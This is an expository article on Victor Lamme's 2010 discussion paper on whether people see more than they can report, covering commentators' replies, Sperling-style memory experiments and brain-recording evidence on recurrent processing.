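# Victor Lamme's "How neuroscience will change our view on consciousness" (2010) and the replies to it

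## The 2010 article and the question it asked

*How neuroscience will change our view on consciousness* (2010) is a discussion paper by Victor Lamme, a neuroscientist at the University of Amsterdam, about how scientists can find out what a person consciously sees. Researchers usually go by what the person says and does. Lamme argued that this is not enough, that people do not reliably know what they are conscious of, and that evidence from the brain should help to draw the line between conscious and unconscious vision. The paper appeared in *Cognitive Neuroscience* (volume 1, issue 3) with nine commentaries and a reply by Lamme. The commentators included Caplovitz, Arcaro and Kastner, Diaz and Britto, and Ibáñez and Bekinschtein.

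The abstract opens with the questions of whether machines or animals are conscious and what happens to consciousness in sleep or in a vegetative state. The argument itself is much narrower and concerns human vision. Lamme thought the wider questions had stayed open because researchers relied too heavily on introspection and behaviour, and that a simple case of seeing was enough to show the mistake.

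### A one-second look

Lamme starts with an exercise in which you look at a ring of coloured objects for about one second, then look away. Did you see all of them, or only the few you can now name? There are reasons for both answers. The ring seemed complete while it was there, with no blank patches between the objects you picked out, but you may not be able to say what was at the lower left.

Introspection, which means attending to one's own experience in order to judge or describe it, does not help much. To check whether you saw the object at the lower left, you have to turn your attention to it, recall it and perhaps put a word to it. If nothing comes to mind, you may have had no experience of the object, or you may have had one that is now gone. Lamme (2006) had already argued more generally, in *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness*, that nobody can know they are having a conscious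 experience without using attention, memory or inner speech, so it is easy to confuse the experience with the functions used to report it.

The philosopher Ned Block had supplied terms for the two answers in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995), which separated phenomenal consciousness from access. Phenomenal consciousness, which Lamme also calls "phenomenality" or "qualia", is what an experience is like for the one who has it, such as how red looks. Access is the availability of information for report, reasoning, memory and the control of action. You clearly had access to the few objects you can name, but the open question is whether you had phenomenal consciousness of the others.

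Answering yes means accepting overflow, the claim that people experience more at a given moment than they can access. Block (2007) argued for it at length in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*. Block uses "access" in a strict sense. Only a few objects at once can enter the small store from which people report, and on this view experience holds more than the store does. In a looser sense, every object in the ring was accessible, because you could have named almost any one of them if you had attended to it in time.

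Block's 2007 argument also does not require that experience could occur without any access. Bananas need air and light to grow, but air and light are not part of a banana. Similarly, the brain's machinery for access might be necessary to produce an experience without being part of it.

The main opposing view is global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars originated and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues have tied to particular brain networks. In this theory, a shared store called the workspace connects the perceptual systems, which supply information, to the systems that use it for reporting, reasoning, deciding and remembering. Whatever enters the workspace becomes available to all the systems that use information, without further processing. According to the theory, information is conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely in this way. Block equates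 the workspace with working memory, the small, stable store that people draw on to make reports, and puts its capacity at about four items.

A workspace theorist will therefore say that you were conscious of only a few specific objects in the ring, and that your impression of having seen them all is mistaken. On this view, each object is clear whenever you attend to it, so you wrongly conclude that all of them were clear the whole time, just as someone might think a refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever they open the door. Block calls this supposed error the refrigerator light illusion. He doubts that it occurs here, partly because people say they see the whole display even when nobody has asked them to pick out a particular item. Lamme criticizes the theory more strongly, treating it as the scientific counterpart of the everyday belief that we know what we are conscious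 of.

### Where to draw the line

Nobody disputes the extreme cases. A person who looks at a face and describes it in detail has seen it. In a technique called masking, an experimenter might show a picture for 5 milliseconds and another right after it. A viewer whose guesses about the first picture are no better than chance has not seen it. Many cases fall between these extremes, with a person passing some tests of seeing and failing others.

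Researchers usually rely on a person's own report to decide whether that person is conscious of something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* describes introspective reports as perhaps the fundamental way to track consciousness. It also counts other behaviour and bodily responses as evidence, but it is difficult to know how to combine these different kinds of evidence.

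Lamme's 2006 article illustrates this with split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. These patients can name an object that appears in the right half of their field of vision. When an object appears on the left, the signals go to the right hemisphere, which in most patients cannot produce speech, and the patients say that they see nothing. Yet many of them can draw the object, pick it out from a row or match it to a word with the left hand, which the right hemisphere controls. If speech is the test, they did not see the object, but if drawing is the test, it is hard to deny that they did. Nothing in the experiment favours either test, and people tend to choose according to what they already believe about language and consciousness.

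Lamme also asked a group of cognitive psychologists to rank behavioural measures by how much weight each carries as evidence of conscious experience. They produced a ranking, but it had no clear point separating conscious from unconscious behaviour. The exercise was informal, but published research has the same problem. Patients with blindsight, who have damage to the primary visual cortex, say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can point to things there. Researchers count the pointing as unconscious. In neglect, a disorder in which patients fail to notice things on one side of space, researchers have taken the failure to look at or handle objects as a sign that the objects do not reach consciousness. They therefore treat locating and handling things as unconscious behaviour in blindsight, but treat its absence as evidence of missing consciousness in neglect. As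 a result, they have drawn opposite conclusions from the two groups about which parts of the brain produce conscious vision.

The choice of a test is thus partly arbitrary, but Lamme did not think it entirely so. In his view, blindsight patients should be believed when they say they don't see, because nothing an experimenter does will restore normal vision in the damaged part of the field, and the information there remains permanently inaccessible to them. When people fail to notice something because their attention is elsewhere, the information is accessible but unused, and they can still notice an important event, such as the sound of their own name. Lamme thought it a real question whether any experience accompanies this unused information, and behaviour does not settle it.

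Block made much the same point using a patient known as G.K., who had visuo-spatial extinction. A patient with this condition can identify a single object on either side, but reports only the one on the right when there is one on each side. With objects on both sides, G.K. denied seeing a face on the left. Yet brain scans showed that the fusiform face area, a region whose activity goes along with the experience of faces, responded almost as strongly as when G.K. did report the face. G.K. may have experienced the face without knowing it, or experiencing a face may require something beyond activity in this region that was missing in this case. Both explanations predict that G.K. will report no face.

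More data of the same kind will not obviously help. Suppose that scientists study only cases in which people are certain of what they see, and look for what their brain states have in common. The shared features will include the machinery that makes the report possible. If scientists count that machinery as part of the experience, they rule out unreportable experience before looking for it; otherwise, they allow for it from the start. Block calls this the methodological puzzle of consciousness research. Chemists don't have this problem with water, because nobody supposes that our access to water molecules is part of what water is.

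### From the puzzle to the argument

Dehaene and colleagues had proposed a middle category, the "preconscious", for information that is active in the visual parts of the brain and that a person could report if they attended to it. As Lamme notes, they added that science did not seem able to address whether such a state involves experience. Lamme and Block both thought science could, but they approached the question differently.

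Block uses inference to the best explanation. He argues that scientists should accept whichever theory makes the psychological and neural evidence fit together best, even if it conflicts with somebody's starting assumptions about access. In 2006 Lamme proposed more bluntly that researchers should stop treating behaviour as the gold standard and fitting brain measurements to it. They should put the two on an equal footing and be ready to let the brain evidence change what they mean by "conscious". Lamme points out that science has done this before, in classing dolphins as mammals and sodium as a metal despite appearances. In the article, Lamme suggests a definition of consciousness in terms of brain processes but treats the general approach as more important than that definition. Block read this as a plan to settle the matter by postulate. That fairly describes some passages, although Lamme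 also gives reasons for preferring one definition to another.

In *Sue Ned Block!* (2008), one of the commentaries on Block's 2007 article, Lamme sided with Block on experience without access but thought the case would have been much stronger if it had included fully unconscious processing in the comparison and used arguments from within neuroscience. The 2010 paper does both.

1. People cannot tell by introspection how much of the ring they saw, and behavioural tests give conflicting answers.
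2. Memory experiments show that, for a short while after a picture has gone, people retain far more of it than they can normally report.
3. Further reports cannot show whether people experience this larger content, because every report depends on attention and working memory. Researchers therefore need evidence from the brain as well.
4. In the clear cases, the brain evidence points to a difference between two kinds of processing. The feedforward sweep, the first fast passage of signals from early visual areas up to motor and prefrontal areas, can run its course without any experience. When people do see something, there is also recurrent processing, an exchange of signals back and forth between areas and within them.
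5. Recurrent processing also occurs in the visual areas when people fail to report something because they were not attending to it. What is missing then is its spread to the frontal and parietal areas that support report. The simplest reading is that these people have the experience and lack only the access.
6. People therefore see much more than they think they do, and global workspace theory explains access without explaining seeing.

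The argument depends mostly on its fifth step. Lamme had already defended this step in his commentary on Block, using Occam's razor, the rule against drawing unnecessary distinctions. If recurrent processing separates seeing from not seeing in the clear cases, he argued, then states that have it belong together, whether or not the frontal areas are involved. A workspace theorist will reply that the frontal areas make the difference, and in 2011 Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett went further, objecting that no experiment could test for experience without access. Lamme accepts that the result offends common sense, and he writes in the abstract that the conviction "My consciousness is mine, and mine alone" will have to go.

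If the argument is right, two well-known findings need a new description. One is change blindness, in which viewers see a photograph, then a blank screen, then the same photograph with something altered, and often miss the alteration even when it is large and the cycle repeats 50 times. Many psychologists concluded that people take in very little of a scene at any one moment. Lamme's account is that viewers experience each photograph richly, but the second experience overwrites the first before they can compare the two.

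Inattentional blindness is the failure to report something that appears unexpectedly while one is attending to something else. In the 2010 article, Lamme concludes that people saw the thing and forgot it. In 2006 he had said only that nobody could exclude this possibility.

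## Behavioural experiments on how much people see

Lamme claims that people see an unexpected object and then forget it, which would mean that they take in more than they can later report. The main behavioural evidence that they do comes from experiments in which people look briefly at a crowded display and learn only afterwards which part to report.

### From letters to rectangles

The psychologist George Sperling introduced the method in *The information available in brief visual presentations* (1960). Sperling flashed three rows of four letters for a twentieth of a second. When people tried to report all the letters, they managed four or five, although they often said they had seen more. On other trials, a high, middle or low tone sounded just after the letters disappeared and indicated which row to report. People then got about three of the four letters right, whichever row it was. They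 could not know the row in advance, so they must have had about three letters from every row, or about nine of the twelve, available when the tone sounded. The advantage shrank as the tone came later, and was gone after about a second. Psychologists call this large, short-lived visual trace iconic memory.

Lamme's group in Amsterdam combined Sperling's method with change detection. Landman, Spekreijse and Lamme (2003), in *Large capacity storage of integrated objects before change blindness*, showed people a textured display of rectangles, then a grey screen for 1.6 seconds, then the rectangles again, and asked whether one of them had turned. People are bad at this task, but they improved when a cue pointed to the place where the change might occur. The cue helped at any time during the grey screen, but not once the second display had appeared. The natural explanation is that a large amount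 of information survives the grey screen and the second display then overwrites it.

In another experiment, the cue sometimes pointed to the wrong rectangle before pointing to the right one. People did as well as they did with a single cue, so attending to one rectangle had not made them lose the others.

Sligte, Scholte and Lamme (2008), in *Are there multiple visual short-term memory stores?*, then measured how much people retain and for how long. They showed 4, 8, 16 or 32 rectangles, each horizontal or vertical, for a quarter of a second. After a blank, a second display appeared, and people said whether one rectangle, marked by a cue, had changed, which it had on half the trials. The cue came 10 milliseconds after the first display had gone, a second after it had gone but still during the blank, or just after the second display had appeared. The last two cues came about a second after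 the first display disappeared, so a longer wait cannot explain any difference in performance between them.

With the immediate cue, people were nearly perfect even with 32 rectangles, but much of this came from the strong afterimage that white rectangles leave on a black background. Scores fell when the experimenters used red rectangles on a grey background of equal brightness, which leave only a weak afterimage. A flash of light before the cue also removed the advantage of the white rectangles.

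When the cue came a second later, people still did much better than with the cue after the second display, and neither the strength of the afterimage nor a flash of light made any difference to their performance. A set of irrelevant rectangles in the same positions did destroy the advantage, even though people knew they should ignore them. Sligte and colleagues concluded that there is a store between the afterimage and working memory, which they called fragile memory, though they allowed that it might instead be a longer-lasting part of iconic memory. In a separate experiment with eight rectangles, the advantage lasted at least four seconds.

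### How a score becomes a number of items

Nobody in these experiments lists the rectangles they remember. They answer "same" or "different" about one rectangle, and the experimenters work out from many such answers how many they must have had in memory. The calculation assumes that a person has stored K of the N items on display. The chance that the cued item is among them is K/N, and in that case the person answers correctly. Otherwise the person guesses and is right half the time. The proportion of correct answers, p, is therefore K/N plus half of the remainder, which rearranges to

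K = N × (2p − 1).

Sligte and colleagues write the formula as (hit rate − 0.5 + correct rejection rate − 0.5) × N. A hit is a correct "different" response, and a correct rejection is a correct "same" response. When changes occur on half the trials, the two rates add up to 2p, so the formulas are equivalent.

In a made-up example, a display has eight rectangles and people answer correctly 70% of the time when the cue comes after the second display. Their capacity is 8 × (1.4 − 1), or 3.2 items. If a cue during the blank raises their score to 90%, capacity becomes 8 × (1.8 − 1), or 6.4 items. With 32 rectangles, the formula magnifies small differences in score, since each percentage point adds 0.64 of an item.

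The formula also treats memory as all or nothing. A score of 90% with eight rectangles could mean that people remember 6.4 of them perfectly and the rest not at all. It could equally mean that they have a rough idea of all eight, good enough to be right nine times in ten. Remembering whether a rectangle is upright or flat does not take much detail, so we cannot infer from a capacity of 6.4 that anyone had 6.4 sharp images in mind.

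### One store or two

In the largest displays, Sligte and colleagues estimated the extra capacity at more than ten items, on top of the usual four or so in working memory. They rotated all the rectangles except the cued one between the two displays, so that people couldn't succeed by grouping neighbouring rectangles into a few larger shapes and remembering those. Anyone who did so would see a change on every trial. But the rotation might have made the late cue less useful by disturbing the cued rectangle's surroundings. A control experiment suggested that this had inflated the difference between the cues by about 20%. With letters and digits or with zodiac signs, which are hard to group, capacity fell for both cues, but it was still about twice as high with the cue during the blank.

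Practice is a more serious problem, because the people in the first two experiments had trained for three hours. Another group later ran four experiments to look for the extra capacity and found none beyond the traditional estimates, although performance approached the Amsterdam level after extensive practice. Training may well explain some of the largest numbers, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the twenty people in the four-second experiment had practised for only 48 trials with each kind of cue and still did better with the earlier cue at every delay.

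Researchers also disagree about what the cue does. As *The development of retro-cue benefits with extensive practice* (2021) explains, many think it works entirely within working memory, for example by protecting one item at the expense of the rest. In that study, ten people practised for about twelve hours each. If the cue gave access to a store larger than the display, their scores should have become nearly perfect. Instead, the benefit of the cue levelled off early at about two items. If the uncued items were in working memory all along, they were already in the store people report from, which leaves Lamme much less to count as experience without access.

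Even if the Amsterdam group is right about the two stores, it does not follow that people experience what is in the larger one. They may experience all the rectangles, with the second display wiping out most of them before anyone can report them. Or they may experience only the few in working memory, while the larger store holds unconscious information that a cue can make conscious. Both accounts predict the same scores, and further reports cannot show which is right.

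### Lamme's test: is the larger store organised like seeing?

Lamme proposed examining the contents of the larger, unreported store. Conscious vision joins features such as colours and edges into objects and interprets them in context, which Lamme calls perceptual organisation. It is also subject to illusions, and to rivalry, in which two incompatible images, one shown to each eye, take turns being seen. If the contents of the store behave in the same way, Lamme argued, they are more like conscious percepts than like unconscious signals.

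There is some evidence that they do. Landman and colleagues found that their cue still worked when changes in size and changes in orientation were randomly mixed, so people seemed to retain whole objects rather than one feature at a time. Sligte and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that objects in the fragile store have already been separated from their background. They say there is growing evidence that the store is perceptual, but do not consider the question settled.

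In their commentary *Explaining seeing?* (2010), Agustín Ibáñez and Tristán Bekinschtein objected to this inference. They accepted that local processing in the visual system might bind features, separate figures from backgrounds and settle competition between interpretations without attention, but they argued that none of this requires qualia. Artificial neural networks and robots can also organise images, and we can explain how they do it without supposing that they experience anything. Perceptual organisation is a function, just as report is, so on this objection Lamme has only chosen a different function as the sign of experience.

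Lamme answered with an example from colour vision. A red apple looks red both at noon and under a lamp, although it sends quite different light to the eye, because the visual system judges each surface against its surroundings. This is called colour constancy. A coloured shape made invisible by masking can still speed up or slow down a person's response to a later colour, an effect called priming. But in the experiments Lamme relied on, the priming depended on the wavelengths in the invisible shape, not on the colour people would have seen. In Lamme's view, the visual system had registered the light without yet producing a colour, and producing the colour is part of conscious seeing.

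This is a fair reply to the charge that the choice was arbitrary. In humans, at least, some kinds of organisation seem to be present when people see something and absent when they don't. But the reply only partly answers the objection, because organisation might be necessary for experience without being sufficient. The colour experiments compare seen colours with masked ones, whereas the items in dispute are neither masked nor reported. Showing that those items are organised shows that they share one feature with what people see.

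### Other readings of the same results

In *Consciousness cannot be separated from function*, Cohen and Dennett explain Sperling's experiment without overflow. On their account, people store the identities of the letters unconsciously, and the tone directs attention to one row before the trace decays. Before the tone, people are conscious of the few letters they have attended to, and conscious that there are others whose identities they do not know.

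Cohen and Dennett answer that the rest of the display does not look blank because attention has more than one form. Focal attention gives a detailed view of a few things. The remaining attention spreads across the scene and gives a coarser view of the rest, enough to tell that there are rows of letters there. People both experience this coarse view and have access to it, as they show whenever they mention it. When a task is hard enough to use up attention, people can miss even the general character of a scene.

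Their evidence that people overestimate what they see includes a variation on Sperling's task by Vincent de Gardelle and colleagues, in *Perceptual illusions in brief visual presentations* (2009). The experimenters sometimes replaced letters with pseudo-letters, shapes that resemble letters but belong to no alphabet. People still said they had seen only letters. George McConkie and Keith Rayner had found something similar in reading in 1975. If a computer replaces every word except the one you are looking at with x's, and updates the text as your eyes move, you do not notice. If it removes the other words, you notice at once. You seem to be aware that there is text around the word without being aware of which words it contains.

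Cohen and Dennett think that people who were conscious of every letter would have spotted the pseudo-letters immediately. A defender of overflow can reply that spotting something requires access, and that a person might experience an odd shape and still mistake it for a letter. But one of the main reasons for believing that people experience all the letters is that they say so, and they say the same when some of the shapes are pseudo-letters. Their reports are therefore poor evidence that they saw each shape in detail, though they may be good evidence that they saw a full display.

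Bert Timmermans, Bert Windey and Axel Cleeremans took a middle position in *Experiencing more complexity than we can tell* (2010), another of the commentaries on Lamme. They pointed out that people can report more than a plain yes or no, such as that they glimpsed something or saw it almost clearly. People can also be aware of one aspect of an object without the others, such as the colour of a letter but not which letter it was. On this view, a person looking at Lamme's ring of objects is partially aware of many of them. This fits the capacity scores, since a rough idea of eight rectangles can produce the same score as a perfect memory of six. It also removes much of the reason to believe in experience without access, because better questions might reveal what a yes-or-no question misses.

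Caplovitz, Arcaro and Kastner doubted that there was so much richness to explain. They argued that vision gives us a best guess about the world, based on limited information. If they are right, the ring could look complete because the visual system infers that it is complete, without determining the appearance of each object in it.

### Later attempts to decide

Several groups have since tried to find a result that one side cannot explain. Claire Sergent and colleagues (2013), in *Cueing attention after the stimulus is gone can retrospectively trigger conscious perception*, tested how a late cue affects experience itself. They briefly showed a faint striped patch on one side of the screen and drew attention to that side or the other, either before the patch appeared or up to 400 milliseconds after it had gone. Drawing attention to the patch's side made people better at judging the tilt of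 the stripes, even when the cue came after the patch. It also made them more likely to say they had seen the patch at all.

The straightforward reading is that the cue turned unconscious information into an experience, as Cohen and Dennett suppose happened in Sperling's experiment. But this experiment used a single, barely visible patch, whereas Sperling's letters were clearly visible. Lamme could also say that people had a faint experience of the patch with or without the cue, and that the cue kept them from forgetting it.

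In *Accurate metacognition for visual sensory memory representations* (2014), Annelinde Vandenbroucke, Sligte, Lamme and colleagues tested whether people know how good their memory is. People did a change-detection task like the earlier ones and rated their confidence in each answer. Capacity was about ten items when the cue came during the blank and just under six when it came after the second display. Confidence tracked accuracy about equally well in both conditions. If the larger store were unconscious, one might expect people to do well while believing they were guessing, as blindsight patients do. The researchers concluded that the impression of seeing a rich scene is accurate.

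People gave their confidence ratings after the cue, when they had already attended to the item and brought it into working memory. The ratings were therefore about something they could now access. They do not show whether people had experienced the item before the cue, or would have experienced it if the cue had pointed elsewhere.

Zohar Bronfman and colleagues (2014) tried to get round this problem in *We see more than we can report* by asking about items that people had not been told to remember. Participants saw a cue marking one row, then four rows of coloured letters, and had to memorise the letters in the marked row. They also judged whether the colours in a set of letters were varied or similar, and on some trials these letters were in the other rows. They did better than chance on those rows, and their memory for the letters did not suffer. The researchers reasoned that people cannot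 tell that colours are varied without registering the individual colours, so participants must have experienced the colours even though their working memory was busy with the letters.

However, people may register colours without experiencing them. Emily Ward, Adam Bear and Brian Scholl (2016), in *Can you perceive ensembles without perceiving individuals?*, used a similar task but changed the colour of every uncued letter partway through a trial, while keeping the overall variety the same. People could still judge the variety, yet many never noticed a change in the whole experiment, and they described their awareness of the individual colours as coarse or absent. Ward and colleagues concluded that people can be aware of how varied a group is without being aware of its members. The missed changes would not persuade Lamme, since he regards failing to notice a change as a failure of memory.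 People's descriptions of their own experience are harder to dismiss, because that would mean rejecting introspection only when it counts against overflow.

In *The methodological puzzle of phenomenal consciousness*, the philosopher Ian Phillips (2018) reviewed this work and argued that each result fits both views, because a defender of either view can always describe the information people had before the cue as experienced or as unconscious without expecting different scores, confidence ratings or judgements of variety. Phillips does not claim that people experience only what they access. The argument seems right for the experiments described here. They have made some versions of each view less attractive, such as the idea that people see every letter in sharp detail, but neither side has had to give up its main claim.

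### Experience noticed too late, or not at all

More recent work has moved away from cues. In *Experiencing without knowing?*, Yoni Amir and colleagues (2023) created a situation in which people had no access to a stimulus while it was present but could later judge what it had been like. In a second experiment, they tested whether unconscious processing, or a reaction to the moment when the stimulus stopped, could explain those judgements, and found that neither could fully explain them. Each experiment had 40 participants. They took this as evidence that a person can have an experience without access to it at the time.

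This is closer to the evidence Lamme needs than another measurement of memory capacity, because participants judge the quality of the stimulus in hindsight. But their judgements still depend on memory. Someone who thinks that experience requires access can say that the stimulus left an unconscious trace, and that people experienced something only when they attended to the trace. And if participants would have noticed the stimulus as soon as they thought about it, they already had access to it in the looser sense.

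Makaela Nartker and colleagues, including Phillips, returned to inattentional blindness in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025). Experimenters usually ask people afterwards whether they noticed anything unusual, and count those who say no as blind to the unexpected object. Nartker and colleagues ran five experiments with more than 25,000 participants in all, and added questions about the object's location, colour or shape. As a group, the people who said they had noticed nothing still answered the added questions better than chance. The researchers also included trials without an unexpected object, and used them to show that people tend to be cautious, saying no when they have some evidence that something was there.

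Lamme was therefore right to doubt that a "no" means the person registered nothing. But the results do not particularly support the idea that people saw the object clearly and then forgot it. A simpler explanation is that many of them saw it weakly, were unsure, and cautiously answered "no". In that case they had some access to the object all along, and a question with more than two possible answers could have revealed that access.

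## Brain recordings and the four stages of visual processing

People's reports of a scene fit both views, so Lamme's case depends on what happens in the brain between the arrival of an image and the report.

### How a mask hides a picture

Signals from the eye pass through a series of visual areas, and each level adds only about ten milliseconds. In monkeys this feedforward sweep reaches motor and prefrontal areas within 100 to 120 milliseconds, while in humans it may take about 200. Neurons respond selectively from their first impulses, some to a colour or a direction of movement and others to faces. The sweep is therefore enough to categorise an image and prepare a response to it.

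Recurrent processing can begin before the sweep finishes, because an area can send signals back as soon as it has received some. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, a study that combined masking with brain scans and electrical recordings from the scalp, dates the first effects of recurrence in humans to about 100 milliseconds, in early visual cortex. Further effects follow at about 175 and 300 milliseconds in an area that responds to objects. The sweep and recurrent processing thus overlap in time, so a recording at a given moment may contain both.

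By the time a mask appears, the sweep from the first picture has already moved beyond the early visual areas, so the mask cannot stop it. But when signals about the picture return to the early areas, those areas are responding to the mask, which interrupts the exchange. This would explain why masked pictures still briefly activate neurons as far away as the motor cortex, while the later signals disappear.

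Magnetic stimulation gives similar evidence. A brief pulse over the back of the head disrupts seeing if it comes about 100 milliseconds after the picture, when the sweep has already passed through the primary visual cortex. A pulse over higher visual areas disrupts seeing when it comes earlier. The order would be reversed if the pulse blocked the sweep, so Lamme concluded that it mainly disrupts the signals coming back.

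Lamme raised another possibility in 2006. The longer face-selective neurons stay active, the more visible a masked face is, so perhaps experience depends on lasting activity in the higher areas, and the exchange with lower areas only prolongs that activity. Lamme proposed blocking the return signals to the primary visual cortex while recording from face-selective neurons, to see whether their activity alone could sustain experience.

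### The four stages

Lamme sorted visual processing by how far the signals travel and whether they travel only forwards. Shallow processing stays within the visual areas, and deep processing extends to the frontal and parietal areas that control action and report.

| | Feedforward only | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|
| **Shallow** | Stage 1: a masked picture that you are not attending to | Stage 3: an unexpected shape that you fail to report because you are attending to something else |
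| **Deep** | Stage 2: a masked stop signal that you do not see but that slows your response | Stage 4: a face that you look at and describe |

Masking determines whether there is much recurrent processing, while the depth of processing depends largely on attention. Images therefore don't all pass through the four stages in order. A masked signal, for example, can reach Stage 2 without reaching Stage 3.

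Dehaene and colleagues use a similar grid and call Stage 3 "preconscious". Lamme and Dehaene's group therefore agree that an unreported image can produce recurrent processing in the visual areas, but disagree about whether any experience accompanies this processing.

Lamme's group looked for this kind of processing during inattentional blindness. People watched a stream of black and white letters at the centre of a screen and reported the white vowels. The textured background behind the letters sometimes contained squares. Half of the people said afterwards that they had not seen any squares, but recordings still showed signs of recurrent processing of the squares in several of their visual areas. In people who reported the squares, the signals spread more widely, possibly to the frontal and parietal areas.

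An experiment with monkeys had a similar result. The monkeys reported whether a figure was present in a texture, and a later, recurrent signal in the primary visual cortex normally accompanied a correct report. The experimenters then added more trials without a figure, which made the monkeys more reluctant to report one. Now the signal also appeared when a monkey failed to report a figure that was there. Lamme thinks this change affected the monkeys' criterion for reporting a figure but not their experience. But a cautious observer may also have weak access to a figure and decline to report it, as the large study of inattentional blindness by Nartker and colleagues suggests many people do.

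### The argument by elimination

People see the image at Stage 4 but not at Stage 1, so either depth or recurrence might explain the difference. Lamme used Stage 2 to decide between them.

In experiments from the Amsterdam group, people had to respond quickly but hold back if a stop signal appeared. They did not see stop signals hidden by a mask, but these signals still slowed their responses and activated prefrontal areas that help to stop a movement. Visual signals can evidently reach the prefrontal cortex and affect behaviour without any experience. Lamme concluded that depth of processing does not make it conscious. That left recurrence as the explanation, so he counted Stage 3, which has recurrence, as conscious.

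The computer scientist Murray Shanahan objected in a commentary that experience might require both depth and recurrence, in the form of recurrent processing that spreads widely through the brain. Stage 2 shows that depth is not enough without recurrence, but not that recurrence alone is enough. Only Stage 4 has both, and the clear cases fit this proposal as well as they fit Lamme's.

Lamme replied by asking how widespread the processing would have to be. Recurrent processing can involve two visual areas or ten, and it can reach parietal areas before frontal ones. Lamme suspects that anyone who requires it to reach the areas that support report does so because they already identify experience with report.

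This reply does not refute Shanahan's point. A boundary can be real even if nobody can say exactly where it lies, and workspace theorists do propose one. They hold that activity spreads suddenly once it passes a threshold, which they call ignition. Lamme's theory has a boundary problem too, because neighbouring neurons exchange signals all the time, and some amount of local exchange must be too little for experience. The elimination argument rules out one simple version of the view that frontal activity makes vision conscious. To conclude that experience arises at Stage 3, Lamme needs further reasons for thinking that recurrence matters by itself.

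One argument for Lamme's view comes from integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed. The theory identifies consciousness with how much a system's parts affect one another as a whole. A purely feedforward system scores zero, however complicated it is, because its later parts never affect its earlier ones. Recurrent visual areas score much higher, with or without the frontal cortex. This supports Lamme only if the theory is true, which many critics doubt.

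Another reason is plasticity, the ability of connections between neurons to change with use. Recurrent processing keeps neurons in higher and lower areas active together, and it involves NMDA receptors, which are important for learning. Lamme suggested that the sweep lets the brain use what it has already learned, while recurrent processing lets it learn something new. That would be a basic difference between the two, but it would not by itself explain why processing that supports learning should feel like anything.

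Lamme also argued that the grid makes attention and consciousness independent. Attention determines how deeply a signal is processed, and recurrence determines whether the processing is conscious. A person can then attend to a masked signal without seeing it, or see an unexpected shape without attending to it. Lamme thought that if only Stage 4 counts as conscious, consciousness becomes little more than another name for attention and report, leaving nothing for a separate science to explain. But the masked signal already shows that attention and consciousness differ, and workspace theorists accept that case. The unattended shape is an example of consciousness without attention only if Stage 3 is conscious, which is the point in dispute.

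### What the commentators' data add

Antti Revonsuo and Mika Koivisto offered evidence that largely supports Lamme. When researchers record electrical activity from the scalp and compare trials on which people see a stimulus with trials on which they do not, they find a negative wave over visual cortex at about 150 to 250 milliseconds and a positive wave after 300 milliseconds. Revonsuo and Koivisto linked the early wave to phenomenal consciousness and the later one to access. As Lamme would expect, the early wave can appear whether or not people are attending to the object's particular features.

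Spatial attention is the exception, because the early wave is missing when people are not attending to the place where the object appears. Lamme had suggested that patients with neglect might see what they fail to report, but if they cannot attend to one side of space, they may lack the experience as well. Lamme could accept that and keep the theory by no longer treating neglect as an example of Stage 3, though the theory would lose one of its most striking applications. The comparison also has a weakness for both sides of the debate, because experimenters sort the trials into seen and unseen by asking people, so even the early wave is a difference between reported and unreported stimuli.

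Naotsugu Tsuchiya and Jeroen van Boxtel argued that recurrent processing is neither necessary nor sufficient for experience. People can grasp the gist of a scene, such as that it shows a beach, from a glimpse so short that there seems to be little time for signals to return. If they experience the gist, the sweep may be enough. On Lamme's account, the sweep already extracts categories, so someone could correctly say "beach" without having had a visual experience of one. But people who report the gist usually say that they saw it. Lamme would be discounting their reports after criticising others for trusting people who say they didn't see something.

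Tsuchiya and van Boxtel challenged the claim that recurrent processing is sufficient for experience by pointing to perceptual suppression, in which a picture shown to one eye disappears from view because of what the other eye receives. If the suppressed picture still causes recurrent processing, recurrence can occur without experience. Lamme cannot easily treat this as a failure of attention or memory, because people may be looking for the picture and still not see it. For his theory to hold, recurrent processing of the suppressed picture must be absent or much reduced. In 2006 Lamme called the evidence from binocular rivalry, a form of suppression, unclear on where in the brain experience arises.

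Anil Seth and Adam Barrett objected more broadly that recurrent processing continues under anaesthesia, in dreamless sleep and during some epileptic seizures, when people seem to have no experience. Lamme had evidence from earlier work with monkeys, in which anaesthesia removed the later signals that separate a figure from its background but left the first responses of the same neurons largely intact. So the kind of recurrent processing that Lamme associates with seeing may stop even if other kinds continue.

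That helps with anaesthesia, but it also means that recurrence alone is not enough for consciousness. Something has to distinguish the exchange of signals in ordinary vision from the exchange in a seizure. Integrated information could distinguish them, since neurons that all fire together carry little information, but then the explanation would be integration rather than recurrence. Lamme's 2006 article lists which aspect of recurrent processing matters as an open question.

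Dias and Britto brought up the orienting reflex, the automatic turning of the eyes, head and attention towards something new. A sudden movement at the edge of your view can trigger it before you know what is there. The reflex is a counterexample to Lamme only if it needs recurrent processing in the visual areas and can happen without experience. On Lamme's account, the sweep reaches the motor areas by itself, so it might start the reflex without recurrent processing. A recording that separated the sweep from recurrent processing during the reflex would be more informative than the reflex itself.

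### Taking away the report

No-report experiments try to keep brain activity involved in reporting out of the recordings by inferring what people see without asking them during the task. Tsuchiya and Lamme, who were on opposite sides in 2010, wrote about the method with two colleagues in *No-report paradigms* (2015).

One of those colleagues, Stefan Frässle, had led an influential study of this kind in 2014. The researchers showed each eye stripes moving in a different direction, so people saw leftward and rightward motion in turn. The eyes follow the motion a person currently sees, drifting with it and then jerking back. The researchers first checked the eye movements against people's reports, then scanned people who only watched. Without reports, changes in what people saw came with only minor frontal activity compared with that in temporal and parietal areas.

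The result did not settle the matter. Other researchers placed electrodes in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had never learned to report what they saw. The researchers could still tell from the recordings which image a monkey was seeing. Electrodes detect activity that brain scans miss, so the frontal cortex may have been involved even when scans did not show it.

In *What Is Wrong with the No-Report Paradigm and How to Fix It* (2019), Block argues that neither result isolates experience, because people and monkeys can think about what they see without reporting it. A monkey that spends hours watching stripes go up and down may well think that they are now going up, and its prefrontal activity would then follow its thoughts. Block calls this the bored monkey problem and concludes that researchers need to remove the thinking as well as the report.

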